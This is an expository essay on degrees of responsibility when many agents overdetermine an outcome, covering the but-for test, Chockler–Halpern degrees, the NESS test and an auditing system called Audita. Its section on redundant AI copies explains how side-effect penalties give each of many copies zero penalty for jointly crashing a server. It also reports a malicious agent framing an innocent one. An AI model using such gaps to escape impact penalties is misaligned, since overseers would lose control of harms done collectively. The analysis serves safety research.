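# Degrees of responsibility when many agents jointly overdetermine an outcome

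## When many act and no single act was needed

Agents often bring about an outcome together, as when voters elect a mayor or firms pollute a river. A measure of responsibility gives each agent a number for its part in the outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such measures, largely because the ordinary test of causation fails when more agents act than the outcome requires.

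In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) give the example of three people walking in the woods who find an injured jogger under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes at least two people. All three lift, and the jogger comes free.

Under the ordinary test, known as the but-for test, an act is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort and criminal law. It appeals because it isolates whether a person's act made a difference, and the philosopher David Lewis built a general theory of causation on the same thought. If the first walker had stood aside, the other two would have lifted the trunk and freed the jogger. The same is true of the second and third walkers, so by this test no walker's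 lift caused the rescue. Looking for a sufficient act instead of a necessary one does not help either, because nobody could have lifted the trunk alone.

Braham and van Hees call this judgement "clearly unsatisfactory", and it is hard to disagree. The rescue had a cause, because the jogger would still be lying there if all three walkers had stood aside. The three lifts together were necessary for the rescue, although no single lift was.

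### Joint necessity, preemption and overdetermination

Two other kinds of case resemble the trunk but give the but-for test less trouble, or trouble of a different sort.

If only two walkers had come by, the rescue would have depended on both, and each would pass the but-for test. This is joint necessity, where the outcome needs every act. Braham and van Hees take an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, in which several firms release effluent into a river and no firm's discharge could do the damage alone. They add a variant in which the harm requires three toxins, and one firm releases two of them while another releases the third. Both firms are but-for causes here, so the test does identify someone as a cause. But it is not obvious whether their contributions are equal, so a question of degree arises even when there are no surplus acts.

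In preemption, a backup cause is available but never takes effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second sees her pull the trigger and holds back. The first assassin's act fails the but-for test, since the second would otherwise have fired, yet the first clearly killed the dictator. Lewis handled such cases by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-flight depends on the first assassin's aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already given up. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

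Lewis's repair does not help with the trunk case. All three walkers are lifting throughout, and the rescue never depends on any one of them. The rescue is overdetermined, meaning that the acts performed were together more than enough for the outcome. Lewis set aside the symmetrical cases, where neither process cuts the other short, because he thought they elicit no clear judgements and so make poor tests for a theory of causation. They are harder to set aside for someone who wants to assign responsibility.

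Whether a case involves preemption or overdetermination can depend on timing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's hits nothing, and his throw is a preempted backup. If both rocks had struck at the same instant, the case would be one of overdetermination.

### Counting the surplus

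Let n be the number of agents who act towards the outcome, q the number of acts that are enough for it, and the surplus n minus q. For the trunk, n is 3, q is 2 and the surplus is 1. A preempted act such as Billy's does not count towards n. The notation fits only cases in which every act counts equally, as votes do, so it does not cover a firm that dumps twice as much toxin as its neighbour.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters, in which Mr. B beats Mr. G. If he wins 6–5, then n is 6, q is 6 and the surplus is zero. Each of his six voters is decisive, meaning that changing that one vote would have changed the outcome. If he wins 11–0, n is 11, the surplus is 5, and no voter is decisive. A supporter of Mr. B acts the same way in both elections, and only the other votes differ. Even at 7–4, where the surplus is only 1, none of the seven votes passes the but-for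 test. Chockler and Halpern think that a voter in the 11–0 election should bear less responsibility than one in the 6–5 election, but still some, and their measure is designed to give that result.

Some legal writers reserve "overdetermination" for cases where q equals 1, such as two firms that each release enough toxin to do all the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the law classes cases like the trunk, where any two of three factors suffice, as "mixed". This section uses "overdetermination" for both, because the but-for test fails in the same way whenever the surplus is above zero.

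### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" can mean at least three things. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. It is morally responsible, in the sense that matters here, if it deserves blame for the outcome. It is legally liable if a court will punish it or make it pay. An agent can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor caused the death, but may deserve no blame if he neither knew nor should have known about the side effect.

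*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) notes that causal responsibility can be a prerequisite for blame and liability, so a causal test that clears everyone could leave nobody to blame or hold liable. Courts mostly reject that result. In Anglo-American law a defendant is usually not liable for a harm that would have happened anyway, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's legal entry lists overdetermination by several culpable people as an exception. If each act would have been enough to cause the harm, everyone who acted is liable, and there is liability in the mixed cases too. In preemption cases, the agent whose act took effect is liable and the backup is not.

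Most of the measures capture less than their names suggest. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures causal responsibility. By design, it leaves out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, both of which they regard as necessary for moral questions. Their companion notion, the degree of blame, adds what the agent should have expected before acting, which is only one part of moral blame. Braham and van Hees state that their indexes measure causal contribution to past events, which must be kept distinct from responsibility. They regard Chockler and Halpern's number as a measure of causal contribution too, despite its name. Shares based on the Shapley value, a game-theoretic method for dividing what a group has jointly produced, divide an amount of blame already assigned to the group, so they represent whatever kind of responsibility that amount represents. None of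 these numbers measures legal liability.

Causal contribution can also be equal when responsibility seems unequal. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) begins with two vehicles that crash if neither brakes. Each failure to brake is a but-for cause. But if one vehicle was able to avoid the collision entirely and the other was not, it seems reasonable to hold that one more responsible.

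Degrees and shares of responsibility both range from 0 to 1, but only shares must sum to one across all the agents. If a rescue requires two walkers to move a trunk together, each can have a degree of 1, but they must split the shares. The law accommodates both ideas. Co-causers of a single harm are commonly each fully liable, and courts that apportion damages in tort may weigh the strength of each party's causal connection. The choice between degrees and shares matters more as the number of agents grows. If a thousand agents contribute in exactly the same way, each one's share must be tiny, but each one's degree can still be large.

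### Redundant copies of an AI model

AI systems commonly contribute to an outcome in exactly the same way, which people rarely do. An operator can start a thousand copies (running instances) of the same AI model as easily as ten. If the copies do harm together, there may be far more of them than the harm required. One standard proposal for keeping an AI system from doing collateral damage then fails for the same reason that the but-for test fails for the walkers.

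Suppose a designer rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room and wants it not to break vases on the way. A side-effect penalty is meant to discourage such damage without the designer having to list every object in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d is how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Much depends on the baseline, which may be the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start (the inaction baseline), or had it done nothing in place of its last action (stepwise inaction). In Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. *Autonomous Alignment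 with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise version.

Suppose 1,000 copies send requests to a server at the same moment, and some number q below 1,000 is enough to bring it down for good. For any one copy, d measures the difference between the resulting world and the world in which that copy did nothing. The other 999 copies would still bring the server down, so d is zero, apart from trivial traces such as one line fewer in a log. Relative reachability, the measure of d that Krakovna and colleagues favour, makes this precise. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. A state with a working server is unreachable from both worlds, so nothing has become harder to reach. Each copy therefore receives no penalty and keeps its full task reward, even though the copies together have permanently brought down the server.

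As in the election, the penalty changes abruptly, but on a larger scale. If the harm requires all 1,000 copies, each receives the full penalty, but if it requires only 999, none receives any. This assumes that each copy has its own switch. If a single signal started them all, Armstrong and Levinstein's "not turned on" baseline would remove all 1,000 at once, and the full penalty would apply.

Choosing another baseline replaces one problem with another. Krakovna and colleagues also consider the state of the world when the agent started. Against that baseline, every copy is responsible for the whole outage, but so is a copy that sent nothing, since the server was up when it started too. They reject this baseline because it gives an agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In their example, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a dish off the belt before a hungry customer can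 eat it.

Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact although no single one does. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They describe this as a patch for one issue and give no assurance that there are no others. Elsewhere in the paper they use similar indifference constructively. Two AIs each compute one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts as having low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. If the target were something people want to keep, the AIs could jointly cause harm under the same arrangement. The penalties for the thousand copies are as follows.

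| Copies needed for the harm | Baseline: this copy idle, the rest acting | Baseline: this copy idle, the rest off | Baseline: starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | full | full |
| between 2 and 999 | zero | zero | full |
| all 1,000 | full | zero | full |

The full penalties in the last column fall on bystanders as well.

Agents who act can also score zero. George and colleagues, who work on robots and automated vehicles, measure how far one agent's movement shrinks the set of collision-free moves open to another, compared with the movement that norms would lead people to expect. In one of their examples, two agents accelerate towards a stationary agent between them. The stationary agent has no collision-free moves left, but each accelerating agent scores exactly zero because the other would have hit the stationary agent anyway. This happens because the method changes one agent's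 act at a time while holding all the others fixed. George and colleagues acknowledge the limit and refer such cases to measures of group responsibility.

Side-effect penalties have also been applied to language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours overall (70.5% of requests, down from 77.5%). The penalty applies directly to harm to the absent team, so the result does not bear on redundancy. The paper also tested automatic feedback that identifies, counterfactually, which code broke a test. If such a search undoes one edit at a time, it would miss two edits that are each enough to break the test.

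A method can easily give every agent a share of blame above zero without separating those who took part from those who did not. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that are harmless alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it together. It splits the joint penalty among the robots. Each robot's share depends on how much lower the penalty could have been had that robot carried something else, plus a fixed amount that prevents negative values, and the shares are then scaled to sum to the joint penalty. If the penalty is all-or-nothing and more robots block the corridor than it takes, no robot could have lowered the penalty by itself. Only the fixed amount is left, so every robot gets an equal share, including any that carried no shelf.

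The question for the thousand copies is which measure gives each one a meaningful, nonzero degree of responsibility. When the agents are officials or employees, this is close to what political theorists, following Dennis Thompson, call the problem of many hands. Chockler and Halpern keep the but-for test and count how many changes to the situation it would take for each act to pass it.

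## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Counting the changes that would make an act decisive requires an exact description of the situation and a rule about which changes to allow. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern took both from a definition of causation for structural causal models, which Halpern had published with Judea Pearl in 2001.

### Structural causal models

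A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that state how some variables depend on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire as an example. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough, FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, FF = min(L, MD). When lightning strikes and the arsonist drops a match, the first equation describes overdetermination and the second describes joint necessity.

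The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but not the other way round. The equations set the values of the endogenous variables, such as L, MD and FF. Exogenous variables stand for factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's motives. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every other variable.

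We can then answer counterfactual questions by calculation. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist hadn't dropped his match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, keep the other equations, and solve again. If lightning struck, the dry forest still burns but the wet one doesn't.

Every verdict depends on the model used. Halpern points out that A can be a cause of B in one model but not in a closely related one, and that there may be no single right model. He regards this as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causation into a dispute about which model best represents the case.

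### The three conditions for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition has three conditions, labelled AC1 to AC3. In the 2001 version, which Chockler and Halpern use, an act is a cause of an outcome if it meets all three:

- AC1: The act and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a way to split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes the act) and W, and to choose values for W, such that (a) the outcome would not have happened if the act had been different, and (b) the outcome still happens if the act stays as it was, even if any of the variables in Z go back to their actual values.
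- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

AC2 is the main condition. Part (a) applies the but-for test to a situation that may differ from the actual one (a contingency). Part (b) restricts which contingencies are allowed, since a sufficiently contrived one could make almost anything look decisive. AC3 rules out "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" as a cause of the broken bottle.

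In the 11–0 election, each of the eleven votes is a cause of Mr. B's victory, although none passes the but-for test. For any one supporter, W can contain five of the other voters, with their votes switched to Mr. G. If the supporter then switches too, Mr. B loses 5–6, which satisfies (a). If the supporter doesn't switch, Mr. B wins 6–5, which satisfies (b).

### From causes to degrees

The degree of responsibility is 0 if the act is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must be changed from their actual values.

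In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the six voters on the winning side has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern also consider a 1001–0 election. Each voter becomes decisive once 500 others switch, leaving a 501–500 result, so each has degree 1/501.

The same reasoning covers every case in which all acts count equally. Suppose n agents act, q acts are enough, and j of the others had stood aside. Then n − j acts remain. If that number is greater than q, the outcome would survive the loss of one more act. If it is smaller than q, the outcome doesn't happen at all. A given agent is decisive only when n − j equals q, so k is n − q and the degree is

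1/(n − q + 1).

| Case | n | q | Surplus | Degree | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Election, 7–4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Election, 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Election, 1001–0 | 1,001 | 501 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |
| Three walkers lifting the trunk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the surplus, meaning how many more acts occur than the harm requires. Two firms that each release enough toxin to do all the harm each have degree 1/2, and so does each of a thousand copies when the harm takes 999 of them. The side-effect penalties discussed earlier fall from full to zero at the first surplus act, whereas the degree falls to 1/2 with one surplus act, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three.

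### Suzy, Billy and the choice of model

The simplest model of the rock-throwing case has three variables, for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle. The bottle shatters if either child throws. This model can't show that Suzy's rock got there first, so it gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which would be right if the rocks had struck together.

A better model adds a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's does. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. In the actual situation both children throw, Suzy's rock hits and Billy's doesn't.

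If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would depend on Billy's throw, so part (a) of AC2 holds. But part (b) must hold even when the variable "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value, 0. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle stays whole, so (b) fails. No other contingency works either, so Billy's throw is not a cause and his degree of responsibility is 0.

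Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. Suppose the modeller holds fixed that Billy throws and that his rock doesn't hit. Both are true, so this counts as no change, and whether the bottle shatters then depends only on Suzy's throw. Her degree is therefore 1. But this involves considering a case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, who has perfect aim, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern and Pearl let the modeller rule out unreasonable settings of this kind. If this one is ruled out, Suzy's throw becomes decisive only if Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so her degree drops to 1/2.

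Chockler and Halpern think the restriction captures a significant intuition. Oddly, though, it lets a throw that did nothing, and has degree 0 itself, halve Suzy's degree. A degree of 1 seems better if the question is who broke the bottle, though 1/2 is defensible if the question is how much difference Suzy could have made, since the bottle would have broken without her. The threshold formula gives 1, because it does not count preempted acts towards n.

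### Bystanders who count as causes

The 2001 definition sometimes counts an act as a cause when it contributed nothing to the outcome. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) discusses a prisoner who will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. A's loading counts as a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. That takes two changes, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

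Halpern and Pearl's updated definition of 2005 avoids this result by making part (b) stricter, so that the outcome must still happen when any subset of the variables in W changes. If C doesn't fire and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's degree is now 0. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues adapt the degree of responsibility to this definition and extend it to causes made up of several acts.

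The updated definition still counts some bystanders as causes. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) reports an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2. Each of the 17 votes for A is a cause of A's victory, and the two votes for B are not. But if there is also a third candidate, C, who receives no votes, the votes for B become causes too. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would lead C by 9–8, and a B supporter who also switched to C would produce a tie. The formula gives each B voter a degree of responsibility of 1/9, slightly less than the 1/8 for each A voter.

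Halpern's modified definition fixes this. It lets the modeller freeze variables outside the candidate cause only at their actual values, so the modeller cannot suppose that A's supporters vote for C. But single acts then usually no longer count as causes when an outcome is overdetermined. When lightning and a match each suffice for a fire, the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of a cause. In the 17–2 election, any eight votes for A together are a cause, and the votes for B are not.

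The joint cause has size n − q + 1 = 17 − 10 + 1 = 8, and dividing 1 by 8 gives the old degree of 1/8. The modified definition thus leaves the degree unchanged in threshold cases, but it gives some bystanders a degree of zero. It also makes it simpler to show that Billy's throw is not a cause, because holding fixed true facts about the situation never makes the bottle's shattering depend on his throw.

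Halpern suggests treating "part of a cause" under the modified definition as what people ordinarily mean by "cause". According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the modified and updated definitions then disagree on only three of the examples he discusses.

The modified definition still counts one kind of bystander as part of a cause. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already changed his mind and never adds the poison. Under the definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause of the victim's survival, so the bodyguard is part of a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already proposed handling such cases by adding assumptions about what normally happens. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee is arguably not as normal as the actual one, so it can't be used to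 show that the bodyguard made a difference.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility is defined for a known set of facts. An agent deciding whether to act usually doesn't know all the facts, so Chockler and Halpern also define the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility the act would have in each situation the agent considers possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each situation.

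Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks can have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

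Before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's will strike it together, hers will strike first, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is the average of these, 5/8.

Now take a copy of an AI model that is about to send a harmful request. One request is enough to do the harm, and the copy thinks it equally likely that 1, 10 or 1,000 copies will act in all. Its degrees of responsibility would be 1, 1/10 and 1/1,000, so its degree of blame is

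(1 + 0.1 + 0.001)/3 ≈ 0.37.

If 1,000 copies act, each copy's degree of responsibility is only 0.001, so its degree of blame is about 367 times as high. Nearly all the blame comes from the possibility that it was acting alone. Even a 1% chance of acting alone would make its degree of blame at least 0.01. A copy that was certain 1,000 would act would have a degree of blame of 0.001.

The result therefore depends heavily on which probabilities go into the sum. Chockler and Halpern allow the sum to use what the agent actually believed, what it should have believed, or what it would believe after the event, and they note that different legal theories have considered all three relevant. In their medical example, a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effect has zero blame by his own beliefs, but his blame is quite high by the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked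 the patient's blood pressure. The corresponding question for a copy is whether it should have known how many others were running.

### How hard the numbers are to compute

A large case may contain an enormous number of contingencies, and computer scientists have worked out how hard it can be to search them. In an NP problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one may take exponentially long. At the next level up, Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can require solving an NP-type problem. A DP problem combines an NP question with the complement of another NP question, and a D₂ᵖ problem does the same with Σ₂ᵖ questions. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is as hard as anything in that class.

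| Definition | Deciding whether a single act is a cause | Deciding whether several acts jointly are a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete with yes/no variables, Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general | Never needed, since causes are always single |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | DP-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved those for the updated one. Halpern proved the results for the modified definition, according to *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024).

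Computing the degree takes only a few more steps. An algorithm can find k by binary search, checking at each step whether the degree is at least some value. For n variables, it needs about log n answers from an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the underlying problem. Under the original definition, computing the degree is complete for the class FP^NP[log n] when the variables are yes/no, and for FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n] in general. Computing the degree of blame requires the same search for every situation the agent considers possible. The searches are independent, so the algorithm can put all its questions to the oracle in parallel.

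These are worst-case results. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Orna Kupferman identify special cases that are feasible in practice. When acts are identical and each counts once, the threshold formula gives the degree of responsibility without a search. The hard cases are those where agents respond to one another in complicated ways.

### What the number means, and what it leaves out

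The best argument for the degree of responsibility is that it has a definite meaning. It measures how far an act was from being decisive. A degree of 1/6 means that five other things would have had to be different for the act to be decisive.

Engineers who want a fault-tolerant system can check that every component has a low degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe a system that must reach a certain condition at some point, and does so in three of its states. Each state has degree 1/3, so the system can survive the failure of any two of them. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues also say that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, a claim that rests on experiments discussed later.

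An obvious objection is that the degrees don't sum to one. They add up to n/(n − q + 1), which is 6 for the 6–5 election and about 1.83 for the 11–0 election. This matters when people have to pay for the damage. Chockler and Halpern imagine that the bottle belongs to Ned and is worth $100. If the rocks strike together and either alone would have broken the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2, and charging each of them their degree times the bottle's value would collect $100. If breaking the bottle takes both rocks, each has degree 1, and the same rule would collect $200.

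Degrees of responsibility need not sum to one, because they are not shares of a whole. Dividing each degree by the total would make them sum to one, but it would also discard the information that makes them useful. When all acts count equally, each of n agents would get 1/n, whether the surplus was zero or 500.

A related worry is that the degree ignores how many others were equally decisive. The winning voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern accept that a winning voter in the second election may feel less responsible, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention that Halpern was working on an alternative based on the Shapley value to separate the two cases.

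The degree also depends only on k, the smallest number of changes that would make an agent decisive, and not on how many ways there are to make that number of changes. Suppose firm A dumps two tonnes of waste into a river, firms B, C and D dump one tonne each, and three tonnes are enough to kill the fish. A becomes decisive if any one of the other firms holds back, whereas a single change makes B, C or D decisive only if A is the firm that holds back. Yet k is 1 for all four firms, so each has degree 1/2. Braham and van Hees's index, which counts sufficient sets, reflects such differences.

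Chockler and Halpern can reply that a distance is normally the length of the shortest route, and that an engineer worried about failures needs to know that length. In their weighted version, the degree is the weight of the act divided by the combined weight of the act and the lightest set of changes that makes it decisive. With tonnes as weights, firm A gets 2/3 and the others get 1/3 each, which looks much better.

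However, the weighted version does not help with the example Chockler and Halpern use to introduce it. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give both people a degree of 1/2. But the porch would have held without either load, so by their own definition both have degree 1. The weighted formula also gives 1 to both, because weights make a difference only when there is a surplus.

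Perhaps the most troublesome objection is that a modeller can change the degree by adding detail. Halpern adds variables to the dry forest that record whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. If the first two are held at their actual value, 0, the forest no longer burns without the lightning, so the lightning's degree rises from 1/2 to 1. The match's degree rises to 1 in the same way. For any number of copies, adding a variable for each possible number of active copies also raises every copy's degree to 1.

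Halpern defends the change in verdict by arguing that including such variables suggests the modeller cares how the fire came about, and without lightning it would have come about differently. That is reasonable for a fire that burns hotter with two sources. For a server that is simply down, the extra variables seem to add nothing, and the contingency they permit (999 copies attack and the server stays up) is as strange as Billy's miss. A modeller could rule it out on the same grounds, but then the degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies the modeller judges reasonable, and parties to a dispute will disagree about that.

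### The measure at work in Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) is a system for auditing accidents that involve groups of AI agents, such as language models directing warehouse robots. It uses the degree to assign responsibility among the agents. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them all in a record that nobody can alter without detection. The operator defines the harmful outcome, such as an injury or a ruined batch.

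The analysis first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which removes preempted acts such as Billy's. It then applies Halpern's modified definition to the rest. Each joint cause gets a grade of 1 divided by the sum of the number of acts in it and the number of variables frozen to reveal it. An agent's degree is the highest grade among the causes it took part in. If two commands were each sufficient for the outcome, each gets 1/2. The system reports a cause only after rerunning the incident without it and confirming that the risk of harm falls. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

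Du and Chen warn that the degrees are "not a normalised allocation" and need not sum to one. They intend the output as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still have to decide who pays what.

They first tested Audita on groups of language models solving maths word problems, with some faults deliberately introduced. They measured the distance between each method's assignment of responsibility and the true one, so lower scores are better. A language model asked to name the culprit scored 0.589, Shapley-value attribution scored 0.223, and a version of Audita that never sees the correct answers scored 0.159. Without the duty checks, Audita scored 0.408, the same as a method that undoes one step at a time, so most of the improvement in this test came from the duties rather than the graded degrees. With the smallest of the three models tested, Shapley-value attribution did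 better than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

On CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents whose structures Du and Chen based on 42 public records of robot accidents, Audita's error was zero. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt allowed "none" as an answer. The correct answers in both tests are themselves Chockler–Halpern degrees, adjusted for duties, so a perfect score shows that Audita computes the degree correctly, but not that the degree is the right measure of responsibility. All the physical accidents were also simulated.

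The tests also exposed a weakness in the causal degree. In 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent made the harm depend on an innocent agent's message, for instance by issuing a harmful command only if that message was present. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time. Audita never found it culpable because it had breached no duty, but anyone who read the degree as blame would have found it guilty.

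The time needed for exact computation roughly doubles with each added candidate cause, from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62.1 seconds for fourteen. At that rate a search over a thousand copies would be impractical, but if the copies are interchangeable, the threshold formula gives the degree at once. The formula also implies that redundant agents lower one another's degrees. Flooding the record with commands that had no effect did not change Audita's verdicts, but adding a third agent whose command was sufficient on its own would lower each degree from 1/2 to 1/3.

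## Shares from counting sufficient sets

Dividing liability for damage requires shares that sum to one, which the degree of responsibility does not provide. Braham and van Hees set out to provide them. Lawyers have long spoken of the "main" or "chief" cause of an accident. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose 1959 book is the classic work on causation in the law, thought such talk was valid but inescapably vague, which leaves open why one cause should count as bigger than another. A measure needs a unit and a rule for adding units up. Braham and van Hees take their unit from the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions.

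### From Hume to the NESS test

Schultz traces the idea to David Hume in *Further Ruminations on Cause-In-Fact*. Hume held that we observe only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, never a tie between a cause and its effect, so calling one event the cause of another implies a general law. John Stuart Mill added that the cause, strictly speaking, is the whole collection of conditions that brings about the effect, although we usually name only one of them. He also pointed out that different collections can each be enough for the same kind of effect, such as death.

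Hart and Honoré were the first to turn this into a test for single causes, according to Braham and van Hees. The philosopher J.L. Mackie gave a more formal version in 1965. Suppose experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough for the fire. It wasn't necessary, because a cigarette could also have started a fire, and it wasn't sufficient, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

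Mackie's first version excluded overdetermined outcomes. He later dropped that restriction but still relied on the but-for test for many single events. When two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, Mackie treats the two shots as a cluster that passes the but-for test as a whole. Schultz objects that nothing limits what goes into the cluster. A cluster that also included the fact that Schultz was wearing a pink shirt at the time would pass too, because the victim would have lived if all three things had been otherwise. Halpern's modified definition also makes the two shots a joint cause, but it avoids this problem by excluding superfluous parts.

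The legal scholar Richard Wright applied the idea to single events without restriction. In his version, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each assassin's shot is a necessary element of a sufficient set that leaves out the other shot, so both assassins are causes. Wright's version still uses the but-for test, but applies it to the sufficiency of a set instead of to the outcome.

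Wright (2023), the main advocate of the NESS analysis, claims in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly use it, including the highest courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Weak and strong forms

Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the test. In the weak form, the act must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but the set may also contain unnecessary members. In the strong form, which is the usual one, the set must be minimal, meaning that every member is necessary for it to be sufficient.

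In the case of the fallen trunk, the three lifts together are sufficient, but no particular lift is necessary to that set, because any two are also sufficient. In a pair, both lifts are necessary. Each lift belongs to two such pairs, so it is a cause under both forms. Now suppose a child was picking up twigs nearby. Two lifts and the child's activity also form a sufficient set. This set counts under the weak form because both lifts are necessary to it, but not under the strong form because the child's activity is unnecessary. The child is not a cause under either form.

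The two forms always pick out the same causes. If a sufficient set would not be sufficient without a certain act, we can remove its unnecessary members one at a time until the set is minimal, and the act will still be in it. The choice between the two forms matters only when we count sets.

### From yes or no to a number

The NESS test gives a yes-or-no answer, so counting seems odd. Braham and van Hees agree that a single contribution has no size. In their example, the five members of a committee have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If only the first two members vote for it, it passes with 55. The first member has more votes than the second but is not more of a cause, because the proposal needed both.

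An act can, however, make many such contributions. In the earlier river example, three tonnes of waste are enough to kill the fish, firm A dumps two tonnes, and firms B, C and D dump one tonne each. Braham and van Hees use an abstract example with the same structure. No firm passes the but-for test, but A seems to have contributed more than the others. A's act is necessary in six sufficient sets, namely A with any one other firm and A with any two others. B's act is necessary in only two, A with B and B with C and D, and C's and D's acts are likewise necessary in two each.

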